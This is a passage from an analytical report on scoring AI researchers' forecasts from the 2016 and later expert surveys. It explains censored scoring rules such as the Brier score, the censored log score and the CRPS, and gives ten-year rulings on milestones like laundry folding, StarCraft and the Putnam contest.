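The survey respondents could not excuse wrong forecasts as nearly right, because other people decided whether each milestone had been reached. An analyst who likes the researchers' timelines could still make that excuse for them, which is another reason to hide the forecasts from the judges.

### Writing a milestone that someone can score

Most of the 2023 disputes came from a few phrases that the organisers could have defined in advance. The replacements below are this report's own suggestions.

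| Phrase in the 2016 survey | What people could dispute | A more scoreable version |
|---|---|---|
| "the best human Starcraft 2 players" | Professionals or the champion? | The ten highest-ranked players on a stated date, with a stated limit on the system's speed |
| "given only" | During training or during use? | Separate lists of what the system may train on and what it receives in the test |
| "a typical human" | Which people, and on which recordings? | The median error rate of 100 adults on a hidden set of noisy recordings |
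| "high grades" | Whose grades, and how high? | An A from at least three of five history teachers who don't know which essays AI wrote |
| "any computer game" | How many games are enough? | 20 games that the judges draw at random from a published list |

Gardner and Tetlock want pundits to make claims clear enough to pass "the clairvoyance test". In the usual version of the test, a clairvoyant who could see the whole future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. She would have to ask about every phrase in the table. Seeing the future wouldn't settle the Angry Birds milestone either, because it depends on what labs could have done, and she would see only what they did.

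Levermore suggests asking what has happened instead of what is feasible. That would make rulings much easier, but researchers would also have to predict which tasks labs will choose to attempt. A low probability for Angry Birds could then mean either that researchers think the task is hard or that they expect no lab to try it. To measure ability, organisers could keep the feasibility question and commission an attempt when the date arrives, although a year of a leading lab's time would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask for two probabilities, one that the task will be publicly demonstrated by the date and one that it will be feasible by then, and score only the first with confidence.

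The question also needs a rule about evidence. The Bing dispute arose because a lab had built a system before the cutoff and released it afterwards. The organisers should say whether a later release can prove that an ability existed before the cutoff, and how long judges will wait for such proof. They should name the judges and decide what happens if the judges disagree.

A more precise test can fail to measure the ability that people care about, and a lab can train a system to pass a narrow test without making the system much good at anything else. A test that relies on a particular competition may also be impossible to run ten years later if the competition has closed. One compromise is to keep the broad milestone, publish a specific test as the normal way to decide whether it was reached, and let the judges overrule the test only for reasons written down beforehand.

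The organisers can do some of this for surveys they have already run. Changing the wording now would spoil comparisons between rounds, but before the next forecasts come due, they could publish how judges will interpret each phrase. That would stop anyone from choosing an interpretation after seeing which one gives the better score, though it wouldn't tell us what the respondents had in mind.

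## How can a forecast be scored before its milestone is reached?

When Levermore checked the 2016 forecasts in 2023, he judged that labs had not reached 22 of the 32 milestones. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning we know only that the event comes after the date of checking. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

A censored milestone, meaning one not yet reached, still provides evidence about the forecast. Each year without a laundry robot counts against someone who expected one early, and slightly in favour of someone who expected one late. It is hard to decide how much weight to give this evidence.

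### Why the milestones already reached mislead

Suppose that Carl forecasts 100 milestones and is perfectly calibrated. He gives each one a constant hazard with a median of 10 years, so his probability that labs will reach it within $t$ years is $1-2^{-t/10}$. (The figures for Carl and the other invented forecasters in this section are this report's calculations.)

After five years, labs have reached 29 of the 100 milestones. All 29 came before Carl's median date, and on average they took 2.4 years. Looking only at these 29 would make Carl's forecasts seem more than seven years too late on average, although they were exactly right. The milestones that would balance the early ones are among the 71 that labs haven't reached yet.

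Waiting removes the bias only slowly. After 10 years, labs have reached 50 milestones, all before the median date. After 20 years, they have reached 75, two-thirds of them before that date.

Now suppose Dora forecast the same milestones with a median of 2.3 years. About half of the 29 milestones reached so far came before her median date, so she looks well calibrated if only those are scored. But she expected labs to have reached 78 by now, not 29. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* (Prince, Bommert and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bias in medicine, where leaving out censored patients makes early deaths too common in the sample and survival look shorter than it is.

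Scoring only the milestones that have been reached can be misleading, as the 2016 survey shows. Of the ten milestones Levermore counted as reached, six had a median forecast of ten years, so they came at least four and a half years early. Judged on those ten alone, the researchers look far too cautious. But they had expected about nine milestones by then, and the median date had already arrived for four that labs had not reached: Angry Birds, StarCraft, Atari after 20 minutes' play, and laundry.

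### Cutting the forecast off where the evidence stops

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, propose censoring the forecast in the same way as the data before scoring it. For Carl, that means keeping the 29% he spread over the first five years and combining the other 71% into a single outcome, "later than now". An ordinary proper scoring rule is still proper when applied to the censored forecast.

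At least three methods can score a forecast before its milestone is reached, and they differ in how much of the forecast they use. A third forecaster, Eve, helps show the difference. She agrees with Carl about the five-year probability but thinks the chance of success will rise over time.

| Years after the survey | Carl | Dora | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 26% | 1% |
| 3 | 19% | 60% | 12% |
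| 5 | 29% | 78% | 29% |
| 10 | 50% | 95% | 75% |

Carl is right about all of these probabilities, so a good score should put him first.

### The Brier score at a fixed horizon

The simplest remedy is to pick a horizon that has already passed and check whether labs had reached each milestone by then. No outcome is censored at that horizon, because each milestone had either been reached by then or not. Levermore used a horizon of 5.5 years.

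At five years, Carl's expected Brier score is 0.207 and Dora's is 0.443. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) separates the part of the score that no forecaster can avoid, which is 0.207 here, from the squared gap between the stated and the true probability, which adds 0.236 for Dora.

Eve also scores 0.207, since she gave the same five-year probability as Carl. The score doesn't reflect that she was wrong about the earlier years. A milestone reached after one month counts the same as one reached after 59 months, and one reached a month after the horizon counts the same as one never reached.

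The result also depends heavily on the horizon, as the jump in the researchers' score from 0.08 to 0.21 in about a year showed.

In return, the Brier score needs little information. The judges only have to say whether labs had reached a milestone by the horizon, not when. If the survey asked about that horizon, the analyst doesn't need a fitted curve either.

### The censored log score

The log score can use the dates. It needs the forecast's density $f(t)$, which is the amount of probability per year around time $t$, as well as the cumulative probability $F(t)$. With a check at time $c$,

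$$\text{Score}=\begin{cases}-\ln f(t) & \text{if labs reached the milestone at time } t\le c\\[4pt]-\ln\big(1-F(c)\big) & \text{if they had not reached it by } c\end{cases}$$

For a milestone that labs reached after exactly three years, Carl's density at three years is 0.0563, or about 5.6% a year, so his score is $-\ln 0.0563=2.88$. For a milestone that labs haven't reached after five years, he had given a 70.7% chance of it taking longer than that, so his score is $-\ln 0.707=0.35$.

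| | Reached after three years | Not reached by five years | Expected average, reached only | Expected average, all milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 2.88 | 0.35 | 2.83 | 1.07 |
| Dora | 2.10 | 1.51 | 1.91 | 1.62 |
| Eve | 2.61 | 0.35 | 3.17 | 1.17 |

Dora does best on the milestones that labs have reached and worst on the full set. Carl comes first on the full set, and this time he also beats Eve.

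Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that this score is proper. Their proof splits the expected penalty for a wrong forecast into two parts, neither of which can be negative. One part is for misjudging how likely the event was to happen by the check, and the other is for misjudging when the early events would come. Dora scores 0.55 worse than Carl, and 0.53 of that comes from expecting too many milestones by year five. Eve's entire deficit comes from misjudging the timing.

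The size of the score depends on the unit of time. Carl's density of 5.6% a year is about 0.47% a month, so the same forecast scores 2.88 in years and 5.36 in months. In centuries the density is 5.63 and the score is −1.73. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, so zero isn't the best possible score. In tests by Rindt and colleagues, their method's average score (with the sign reversed, so that higher is better) ranged from −0.39 on one dataset to 1.55 on another. This difference doesn't show that the events in the second dataset were easier to predict.

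Switching from years to months adds $\ln 12$, about 2.48, to every forecaster's score on each milestone that labs reached, and nothing on the others. The difference between two forecasters' scores stays the same, so comparing a forecast with a naive baseline is fair if both use the same unit. Skill scores do change, because they divide one score by the other. With Dora as the baseline, Carl's skill is 34% in years and 23% in months.

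A worse problem for the survey is that no respondent stated a density, so the density comes entirely from the curve that the analyst draws. For the translation milestone, the straight line through the median answers has a density of 10% a year just before the seven-year point and 5% a year just after it. If a lab reached the milestone a day after that point instead of a day before, the researchers' log score would be worse by 0.69. The gamma curve passes smoothly through about 9% a year at the same point (both figures are this report's calculations). The Brier score was nearly the same for both curves.

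The exact date on which a task became feasible is also hard to establish. Judges who rule once a year can avoid both problems by scoring the probability that a forecast gave to the whole year in which the task became feasible. If they rule that a milestone was out of reach after two years and feasible after three, the score is $-\ln\big(F(3)-F(2)\big)$, which is 2.84 for Carl. *Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018) gives this version of the score for events known to fall within a given interval. The score uses an ordinary probability, so it has no unit of time, but every forecaster must be scored on the same intervals.

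### The continuous ranked probability score

Another way to use the dates is to calculate the Brier score at every horizon from the survey to the present and average the results. Let $o(s)$ be 1 if labs had reached the milestone by time $s$ and 0 if they hadn't. With a check at time $c$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{c}\int_0^c\big(F(s)-o(s)\big)^2\,ds$$

Without the division by $c$, the integral is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), except that it stops at the present instead of running over all possible times.

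For the milestone that labs reached after three years, Carl's penalty at each horizon up to year three is $F(s)^2$, because he gave some probability to labs reaching the milestone by then and they hadn't. From year three to year five, his penalty is $(1-F(s))^2$, because he still had some doubt that they would have reached it by then. His average penalty over the five years is 0.238. For a milestone that labs haven't reached after five years, his penalty is $F(s)^2$ at every horizon, and the average is 0.031.

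Over all 100 milestones, the expected scores are 0.124 for Carl, 0.127 for Eve and 0.251 for Dora. The order is the same as with the log score, but Eve is much closer to Carl. The CRPS penalises her for the gap between her cumulative probabilities and the true ones, which is never more than about eight percentage points.

Carl's average of 0.124 includes the early horizons, when almost nothing has happened and low probabilities score well, so its being lower than his 0.207 at the five-year horizon doesn't mean he forecast better. Analysts should compare the average only with a baseline's average over the same period.

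The integral should stop at the check date even for milestones that labs have already reached, although we know the status of those milestones at every later horizon too. Avati and colleagues proposed a version that uses this knowledge by continuing the integral past the check date for events that have happened and stopping it there for those that haven't. They stated that this version was proper, but Rindt and colleagues showed that it isn't. If everyone has the same check date, a forecaster can lower her expected score by claiming that the event is certain to happen by then, whatever she believes.

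This version has the same flaw as looking only at the milestones already reached. Carl gave many milestones a good chance of coming after year five, and this version penalises him for that on the 29 that came earlier but doesn't credit him for it on the other 71. His expected score is 1.68 years and Dora's is 1.28, so Dora wins when Carl should. (The scores are in years because this version doesn't divide by the length of the period.) If the integral stops at five years for every milestone, Carl scores 0.62 and Dora scores 1.25, so Carl wins.

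For this survey, the CRPS seems a better choice than the log score with a density. It uses cumulative probabilities, which are what respondents gave, and one confident mistake can't ruin the average. Avati and colleagues also prefer it, because the log score penalises confident errors so heavily that it pushes statistical models towards vague forecasts. But the CRPS needs a probability for every horizon that has passed. In the fixed-years framing, the earliest stated probability is for ten years, so the CRPS for the first decade would depend as much on the analyst's curve as on the researchers' forecasts. The Brier score at ten years is safer there.

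### Do the survey forecasts need censoring weights?

In medical studies, censoring remains even when the chosen horizon has passed, because patients join at different times and some drop out. At a five-year horizon, for example, some patients were last seen alive after only two years, so nobody knows whether they survived for five.

Erika Graf and colleagues proposed a solution in 1999, which Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018) explain in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*. The method uses patients whose status is known to represent those whose status isn't, weighting each known patient by one divided by the probability of still being under observation at the relevant time. Statisticians call this inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting.

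Suppose that 80% of the patients in a trial joined at least two years before it closed, and 50% joined at least five years before. To calculate the five-year Brier score, a statistician gives a patient who was alive after five years a weight of $1/0.5=2$, because half of such patients would have joined too late to be observed for five years. A patient who died after two years gets a weight of $1/0.8=1.25$. A patient who was still alive when observation ended after two years gets no weight, and the extra weight on the other patients compensates.

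This weighting is unnecessary for the 2016 survey. All 32 milestones have the same survey date and the same checking date, so at any horizon up to the check, the probability that a milestone is still under observation is 1. Every weight is then 1, and the weighted score is the ordinary Brier score. At a horizon beyond the check, the probability is 0 and the weight is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. Jonkers and colleagues note that analysts can score forecasts directly when the study design fixes the censoring time. An analyst should still choose the checking date in advance, because waiting for a burst of successes before checking would make the researchers' forecasts of progress look too slow.

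### Pooling surveys from different years

Pooling the 2016 answers with those from 2022, 2023 and 2024 combines forecasts that have been tested for different lengths of time. By late 2026, there are ten years of evidence on the 2016 forecasts and only about three on those from October 2023.

Suppose Carl made 100 forecasts in each of two surveys, one five years ago and the other three years ago. Within five years of the first survey, labs reached 29 of the milestones and missed 71. They have already reached 19 from the second survey, which will count as reached within five years, but the outcome of the other 81 is still unknown. An analyst who includes every forecast with a known outcome counts 48 successes out of 119, or 40%, when the true rate is 29%, which again makes Carl look too slow.

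Weights can correct this if the two sets of milestones are equally hard and AI progresses at the same pace after both surveys, but these are strong assumptions. Kvamme and Borgan found that the weights can mislead when information about a case indicates how long it could have been observed, and the year of a survey gives this exactly.

In their main example, they predicted how long customers of KKBox, a music-streaming service, would keep their subscriptions, with all observation ending on 29 January 2017. One method handled the censored customers properly. The other dropped them, which made cancellations look too likely. At long horizons, the usual weighted Brier score favoured the method that dropped them.

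They propose a rule that needs no weights. The score at a horizon of $h$ years includes only cases that started at least $h$ years before the check, whether or not the event has happened. Under this rule, the proper method scored best. For the surveys, this means that if researchers forecast a milestone in October 2023 and labs reached it in 2025, it must stay out of the five-year score until October 2028. This delays the use of some information, but it treats early successes and slow milestones alike.

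Weights can also make a score unreliable if they depend on the forecast being scored. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) adapts several scores to censored data using weights that depend on the true distribution of event times. Nobody knows that distribution in practice, so one substitute is to take the weights from each forecaster's own predicted distribution. When Jonkers and colleagues tried this with the log score on simulated data, a false forecast scored better than the true one under three of the four censoring patterns they tested.

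The censored log score and the CRPS make it easier to pool forecasts from different years, because each forecast can have its own cut-off. The CRPS would cover ten years for a 2016 forecast and three for a 2023 forecast, so the analyst would have to decide in advance whether to give equal weight to each forecast or to each year.

Because the 2023 survey repeated the 2016 tasks, a single laundry robot would resolve forecasts from both, so pooling the surveys adds less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. If a task was already feasible on the day of the later survey, its date is zero years after that survey. A gamma curve with a shape parameter above 1 has zero density there, so the log score would be infinite, but the CRPS would remain finite.

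### Testing calibration when most dates are missing

Haider and colleagues devised a calibration test, called D-calibration, that uses the whole forecast distribution. For each event, the analyst finds the probability the forecaster gave to it happening by the date it did. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of these probabilities should fall between 0 and 10%, another tenth between 10% and 20%, and so on. The analyst then uses a standard statistical test to check whether the ten groups are close enough to equal in size.

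Censored cases have no date, so the method spreads each one evenly over the remaining part of the distribution. Carl's cumulative probability after five years is 29.3%, so each of his 71 censored milestones counts as a small fraction of a case in every group from there up to 100%. All ten of his groups end up with about ten milestones. Dora fails badly because her cumulative probability is already 77.8%, so the same 71 milestones are spread over the remaining 22.2%, and her last two groups get about 32 each.

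The weakness is that a censored case fills the later groups evenly by assumption, so heavy censoring makes almost anything look calibrated. Haider and colleagues point this out for patients whom doctors lose track of at the start, and Avati and colleagues make the same criticism. The results on real patients fit it. Haider and colleagues tested six methods on eight medical datasets. On one with 2,402 cancer patients, 37% of them censored, only two of the six methods passed. On the two datasets where more than 80% of the patients were censored, all six passed. (With few deaths, any test would also have trouble detecting errors.)

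One method passed the calibration test on all eight datasets while giving every patient the same survival curve, so passing doesn't show that a method can discriminate between cases. In Levermore's check, 69% of the milestones were censored, so passing would have been weak evidence even of calibration.

### The years after the check

The last forecaster, Finn, copies Carl's probabilities for the first five years and then predicts that labs will never reach any milestone still outstanding. At a five-year check, he gets the same Brier score, censored log score and CRPS as Carl, and the same D-calibration result. A forecaster who copied Carl for five years and then predicted that labs would reach all the remaining milestones the next day would get the same results too.

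Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if only the forecaster's true belief gets the best expected score. Jonkers and colleagues explain that no rule can have this property for the part of a distribution beyond the period of observation, because forecasts that differ only there predict the same data. In their example, a study follows patients for two years, so any five-year probability estimated from it relies on extrapolation.

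Extrapolation is sometimes reasonable. If Carl has good grounds for thinking that the hazard is constant, five years of evidence about its size also apply to year 20. But the score can't provide those grounds, and the survey respondents gave only three numbers, with no reasons for expecting progress to continue along any particular curve. In both framings of the 2023 survey, the 50% date for AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers is still more than a decade away, so a check in 2026 can test only the small probability respondents gave to the first three years.

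## What happens to the score after ten years?

The ten-year mark of the 2016 survey passed in May and June 2026. Nobody seems to have published a new score since then, so the rulings and scores below are this report's own. They start from the median answers in AI Impacts' table.

The evidence puts the Brier score for the fixed-probabilities answers somewhere between 0.17 and 0.38, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. The fixed-years answers, which nobody could score until now, probably did worse.

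### Labs have until the middle of 2027

The definition of "feasible" gives a lab a year of work, which runs until mid-2027. If a lab shows a robot folding laundry at human speed in March 2027, that will be good evidence that the milestone was feasible by mid-2026. It won't be proof, because the lab may have relied on something that another group invented after that date. A judge can therefore rule in December 2026 that labs have met a milestone, but must wait until mid-2027 to rule that they missed it.

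Levermore handled the extra year by moving the forecast date back. In December 2026, his method would test what researchers expected to happen within 9.5 years. That hardly changes the fixed-probabilities answers, since most of the 50% forecasts become about 46%. But the fixed-years group gave no probability for 9.5 years, so it is simpler to keep the ten-year forecasts and leave the unmet milestones unresolved.

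The 32 milestones are each ruled "met" or "unclear" here, never "not met". Each unclear milestone is counted once as a success and once as a failure.

### Fifteen forecasts of exactly 50%

In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median 50% date was exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 milestones. Each of those forecasts scores 0.25 whatever happened, so whether the researchers beat someone who always said 50% depends on the other 17.

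| Chance of being feasible within ten years | Milestones |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | 9 |
| About 55–65% | 4 |
| Exactly 50% | 15 |
| 10% or less | 4 |

Four of these probabilities come from a straight line between the 50% and 90% dates, and the one for the Putnam contest comes from a line that starts at zero. Three of the nine milestones in the top row had a 90% date before the ten-year mark. Their probabilities stay at 90% here because the respondents gave no higher figure.

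The 15 forecasts of 50% are still a good test of calibration. In 2023, Levermore expected that another five years would give a good sense of how the researchers had done on their 50% estimates. Labs have already met seven of the 15, when perfect calibration would mean seven or eight, and the other eight are unclear. If labs turn out to have met five or more of those eight, the total will be at least 12. That would have less than a 2% chance of happening if the milestones were independent and each really had a 50% chance. (They aren't independent, so it would be less surprising than that.)

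### What labs had shown by December 2026

Labs that could do something in 2023 can presumably still do it, so Levermore's ten successes carry over. Readers disputed two of them, sorting and Python, because of the wording.

The history essay brings the total to eleven, because the cutoff that excluded Bing's essays in 2023 no longer matters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also credits ChatGPT and GPT-4 with the essay and with answering easily searchable questions better than an expert.

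The twelfth success is the 5 km city race on two legs. In April 2026, a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50:26, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The human record is 57:20. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reports that the robot found its own way round the course, and that a second, remotely controlled robot finished in 48:19. At the first robot's average pace, 5 km takes about 12 minutes, faster than any human has run it. The race fell within the ten years, so the ruling doesn't need the extra year.

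Laundry is much harder to judge, because robots have recently become reliable without clearly becoming as fast as a clothing store employee:

- Memo, a home robot from the American company Sunday, folded 1,860 garments in 20 homes it had never seen before. It worked without remote control for 99.8% of the time, according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*.
- A robot from the French company Gobano folded towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate, but at only 68% of a human worker's rate, as DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reports.
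- A company called XYZ cut its robot's folding time from about 50 seconds to about 25, with a 96% success rate, according to Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026).

Towels are also easier to fold than a shop's mixture of clothes. Wai-keung Fung, who works on robots at Cardiff Metropolitan University, wrote in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) that folding remains a challenge because clothes differ in shape, size, material and creasing. A leading lab may or may not close the gap by mid-2027.

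The StarCraft milestone has been close to being met for years. AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018, according to DeepMind (2019), but it never clearly beat the champions.

A more recent paper, *JEV-Star* (2026), describes an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 for planning. The agent won both its games against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, but that is a much easier test than playing a champion, and it received structured data about the game instead of the video that the milestone requires. Whether the StarCraft milestone has been met therefore remains unclear, although a lab could probably meet it in a year.

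The biggest surprise is mathematics. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam contest within 34 years and of proving publishable theorems within 43 years. Ten years later, AI is proving dozens of new theorems. In January 2026, one forecaster predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. Midway through the year, she decided that this prediction had clearly failed, as she describes in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

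She then found the question more ambiguous than she had assumed. The survey's theorem milestone is also ambiguous. It requires a system that works "routinely and autonomously" and comes up with the theorems as well as the proofs. AI can prove publishable theorems, but whether it can also come up with them routinely is less clear. The Putnam milestone doesn't have this ambiguity. The contest's problems are for undergraduates and have known solutions, so they should be easier than open research questions, and this report counts the milestone as met, which brings the total to 13.

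The table gives the rulings for the 17 milestones that decide the fixed-probabilities score. "By 2023" means Levermore had already counted the milestone as met.

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 90% | 50% | Met | By 2023 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 90% | 50% | Met | By 2023, but disputed |
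| Answer simple factual questions | 90% | 50% | Met | By 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 90% | 70% | Met | By 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at StarCraft II | 90% | 70% | Unclear | Close in 2019, and likely with a year's work |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 90% | 90% | Unclear | Labs have had little reason to try |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 90% | 40% | Unclear | Perhaps within reach in 2023 |
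| Fold laundry | 90% | 55% | Unclear | Reliable, but perhaps too slow |
| Provide telephone banking | 90% | 40% | Unclear | Must not annoy customers more than people do |
| Write a high-school history essay | 65% | 25% | Met | Bing's essays in 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 65% | 50% | Unclear | Disputed in 2023, and probably met since |
| Recognise an object after seeing one image | 57% | 25% | Unclear | Unmet in 2023, and probably met since |
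| Beat the best at Go with a human amount of practice | 55% | 10% | Unclear | Perhaps within reach in 2023 |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 10% | 20% | Unclear | Unmet in 2023 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 10% | 5% | Unclear | AI must also choose the theorems |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 10% | 1% | Unclear | Unmet in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 7% | 5% | Met | AI proves harder theorems |

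### How good or bad could the score be?

Eleven of the 17 milestones have unclear outcomes. The best case assumes that each of these turns out the way the researchers thought more likely, and the worst case assumes the opposite. The hindsight share differs between the two cases.

| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all 32 milestones | 0.168 | 0.385 |
| Brier score, the 17 | 0.095 | 0.504 |
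| Brier score of the hindsight share, the 17 | 0.145 | 0.249 |
| Log score, all 32 milestones | 0.512 | 1.096 |
| Log score, the 17 | 0.352 | 1.452 |
| Log score of the hindsight share, the 17 | 0.466 | 0.691 |

Even in the best case, the hindsight share for all 32 milestones depends on how many of the eight unclear milestones among the 50% forecasts labs met. Those eight can't change the researchers' score of 0.168. The hindsight share scores 0.226 if labs met none of them, which is much worse than the researchers' score, and 0.085 if labs met all of them, which is much better.

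Eight unclear milestones with forecasts of 90% or 10% account for most of the gap between the best and worst possible scores. Each wrong forecast among them raises the score for all 32 milestones by 0.025. If labs have met the translation, one-image recognition and Go milestones, the researchers can be wrong on three of those eight and still score below 0.25. If labs have met none of those three, the researchers can be wrong on only two.

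Two losses seem about right if the theorems count as met, laundry doesn't, the other six are decided in the researchers' favor, and labs have met the translation, one-image recognition and Go milestones. This is a fairly generous guess because it assumes that labs could have met the telephone banking, Angry Birds, StarCraft and Atari milestones.

After ten years, the Brier score for all 32 milestones is 0.218, better than the 0.25 from giving every milestone a 50% chance. On the 17 alone it is 0.190, which is worse than the 0.145 from using the hindsight share. It is also worse than the 0.179 from giving each of the 17 the researchers' own average probability of 64%, which someone could have done in 2016. The two maths milestones, theorems and the Putnam contest, account for just over half of the squared error on the 17, and without them the researchers would look like good forecasters.

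Reversing the disputed ruling on sorting made no difference to the Brier score in 2023. At ten years, it would add 0.025 to the score in every case above, because the ten-year forecast is 90%.

### Which way of asking worked better?

The ten-year mark is the first chance to compare the accuracy of the two framings on these milestones without fitting a curve to the fixed-years answers.

The two groups expected quite different amounts of progress. By this report's calculation, the fixed-probabilities group's medians add up to 18.4 milestones within ten years, and the fixed-years group's add up to 12.9. Labs have met at least 13, which already reaches the fixed-years total. Another 19 milestones are still unclear, and each further success would make the fixed-years group look more cautious.

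All 32 rulings matter for this comparison, because the fixed-years group didn't say 50% for most of the 15 milestones that drop out of the other score. These are its answers for those 15:

| Milestone | Fixed years | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | 65% | Met |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 50% | Met |
| Write simple Python code | 50% | Met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 50% | Met |
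| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 40% | Met |
| Explain its moves in computer games | 30% | Met |
| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | 30% | Met |
| Imitate a particular singer's new song | 60% | Unclear |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | Unclear |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 50% | Unclear |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | Unclear |
| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 30% | Unclear |
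| Compose a Top 40 song | 27.5% | Unclear |
| Play a random computer game like a novice | 25% | Unclear |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 20% | Unclear |

Scored separately, the fixed-years answers range from 0.207 to 0.450 and the other framing's answers from 0.168 to 0.385. Comparing these heavily overlapping ranges is misleading because each milestone has the same outcome for both groups. The scores below use the same outcomes for both, and are expected scores where the outcomes are uncertain.

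| Outcome of the 19 unclear milestones | Brier, fixed probabilities | Brier, fixed years | Log, fixed probabilities | Log, fixed years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None met | 0.310 | 0.258 | 0.890 | 0.741 |
| Each has a 25% chance of having been met | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| Each has a 50% chance of having been met | 0.276 | 0.328 | 0.804 | 0.950 |
| All met | 0.243 | 0.398 | 0.718 | 1.159 |

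The framings tie on both scores if each unclear milestone has about a one-in-four chance of having been met. If the chance is higher, the fixed-probabilities answers score better. One in four seems too low for a list that includes translation, StarCraft and reading aloud, so the fixed-probabilities answers probably did better.

The fixed-probabilities group could still lose. If every unclear ruling favoured the fixed-years group, that group would win by 0.069, and if every one went against it, it would lose by 0.173. Telephone banking and the 20-minute Atari milestone matter most, so they are the most worth investigating. The fixed-probabilities group gave each of them 90% and the fixed-years group gave each 40%, so each ruling moves the gap by 0.031.

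With the same guesses as before for the 17, the fixed-probabilities answers score 0.218. The fixed-years answers score between 0.291 and 0.363, depending on the eight unclear milestones in the last table. The gap is at least 0.073. Its standard error could be as large as 0.045 even if the milestones were independent, so luck could explain a gap near that minimum.

The fixed-probabilities group did better because it was more optimistic, in a decade when AI advanced quickly. It gave the 13 milestones that labs have met an average chance of 60%, and the other 19 an average of 56%. The fixed-years group's averages were 43% and 38%. Neither group was much good at picking out the milestones that labs would clearly meet, so the result doesn't show that asking for dates draws out better knowledge of AI. The same framing could do worse in a slower decade.

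The organisers hedged by giving the two framings equal weight, which would have helped a little. Averaging the two medians for each milestone gives a Brier score 0.016 better than the average of the two framings' scores. At the tie point, where each framing scores 0.293, the averaged forecast scores 0.277, better than either framing. With the guesses above, it scores between 0.238 and 0.274, so including the fixed-years answers would have made the score at least 0.02 worse than using the fixed-probabilities answers alone.

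## Do later surveys and other forecasters score any better?

The later surveys don't show that researchers have become better at forecasting AI. In 2022, respondents expected to wait years for several things AI could already do. In 2024, the median respondent's date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 28 years too late. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate prediction, also underestimated how fast AI would progress. It is much harder to tell which group did best because they mostly answered different questions.

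### Respondents in 2022 put finished work in the future

Alexander compared the 2022 medians with the dates on which he thought AI had reached each milestone. He counted nine milestones that AI had reached by early 2023, and all nine came before the median date. Eight came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. (He calls the range from the 10% date to the 90% date a 90% confidence interval, but it covers only 80%.)

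The count should probably be eleven, because his table for the 2022 survey lists as unmet two milestones that his table for the 2016 survey lists as met: transcribing speech, in 2022, and showing a filmed scene from a new angle, in 2021.

AI had reached three of the nine milestones before the survey went out. In 2019, the program Pluribus beat human poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, yet the 2022 median forecast for AI winning the World Series was 2027. AI reached the Python and image-grouping milestones in 2021, but the median forecast for both was 2025.

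Respondents may have assumed that a question about an already solved task must be asking for something harder. Alexander tested this explanation on five milestones that he credits to ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended. Respondents couldn't have mistaken those for trick questions, but their median forecasts were still between four and ten years.

He puts the right answer for those five at three months. But the survey counts a task as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year, and OpenAI was a few months from release, so the right answer was closer to zero. The eight big misses therefore came mostly from researchers not knowing what the best labs could already do, which is a different failing from poor foresight.

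Only 45 of the about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. Alexander suggests that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable ("five years" for a moderately hard task) instead of working out a date. If they did only that, every date would have moved six years later between the two surveys. The median shift was three years, halfway between that and the zero shift expected if they had stuck to their dates.

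By this report's count from his tables, the median forecast was exactly ten years for 15 milestones in 2016 and exactly five years for 16 milestones in 2022. Eight milestones are in both groups, so their forecast date moved only from 2026 to 2027. Respondents allowed for the time that had passed, but they seem to have done it in round numbers.

The 2022 answers were also poor at separating earlier milestones from later ones. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to solve the tasks and the actual order. The ten-year check's rulings give a similar result. When each of the 13 milestones that labs have met is paired with each of the 19 that are still unclear, the 2022 medians put the met one earlier 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the 2016 medians and 50% for guessing (this report's calculation, counting ties as half). This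 is a small improvement, given that the 2022 respondents could have looked up several of the answers.

### Scoring a milestone that AI has already met

If AI could do a task on the day of the survey, the outcome is 1 at every horizon, and the Brier score at time $t$ is simply $(1-F(t))^2$. Suppose a researcher gives the poker milestone a median of five years, with the same chance of success in each year. By this report's calculation, she scores as follows:

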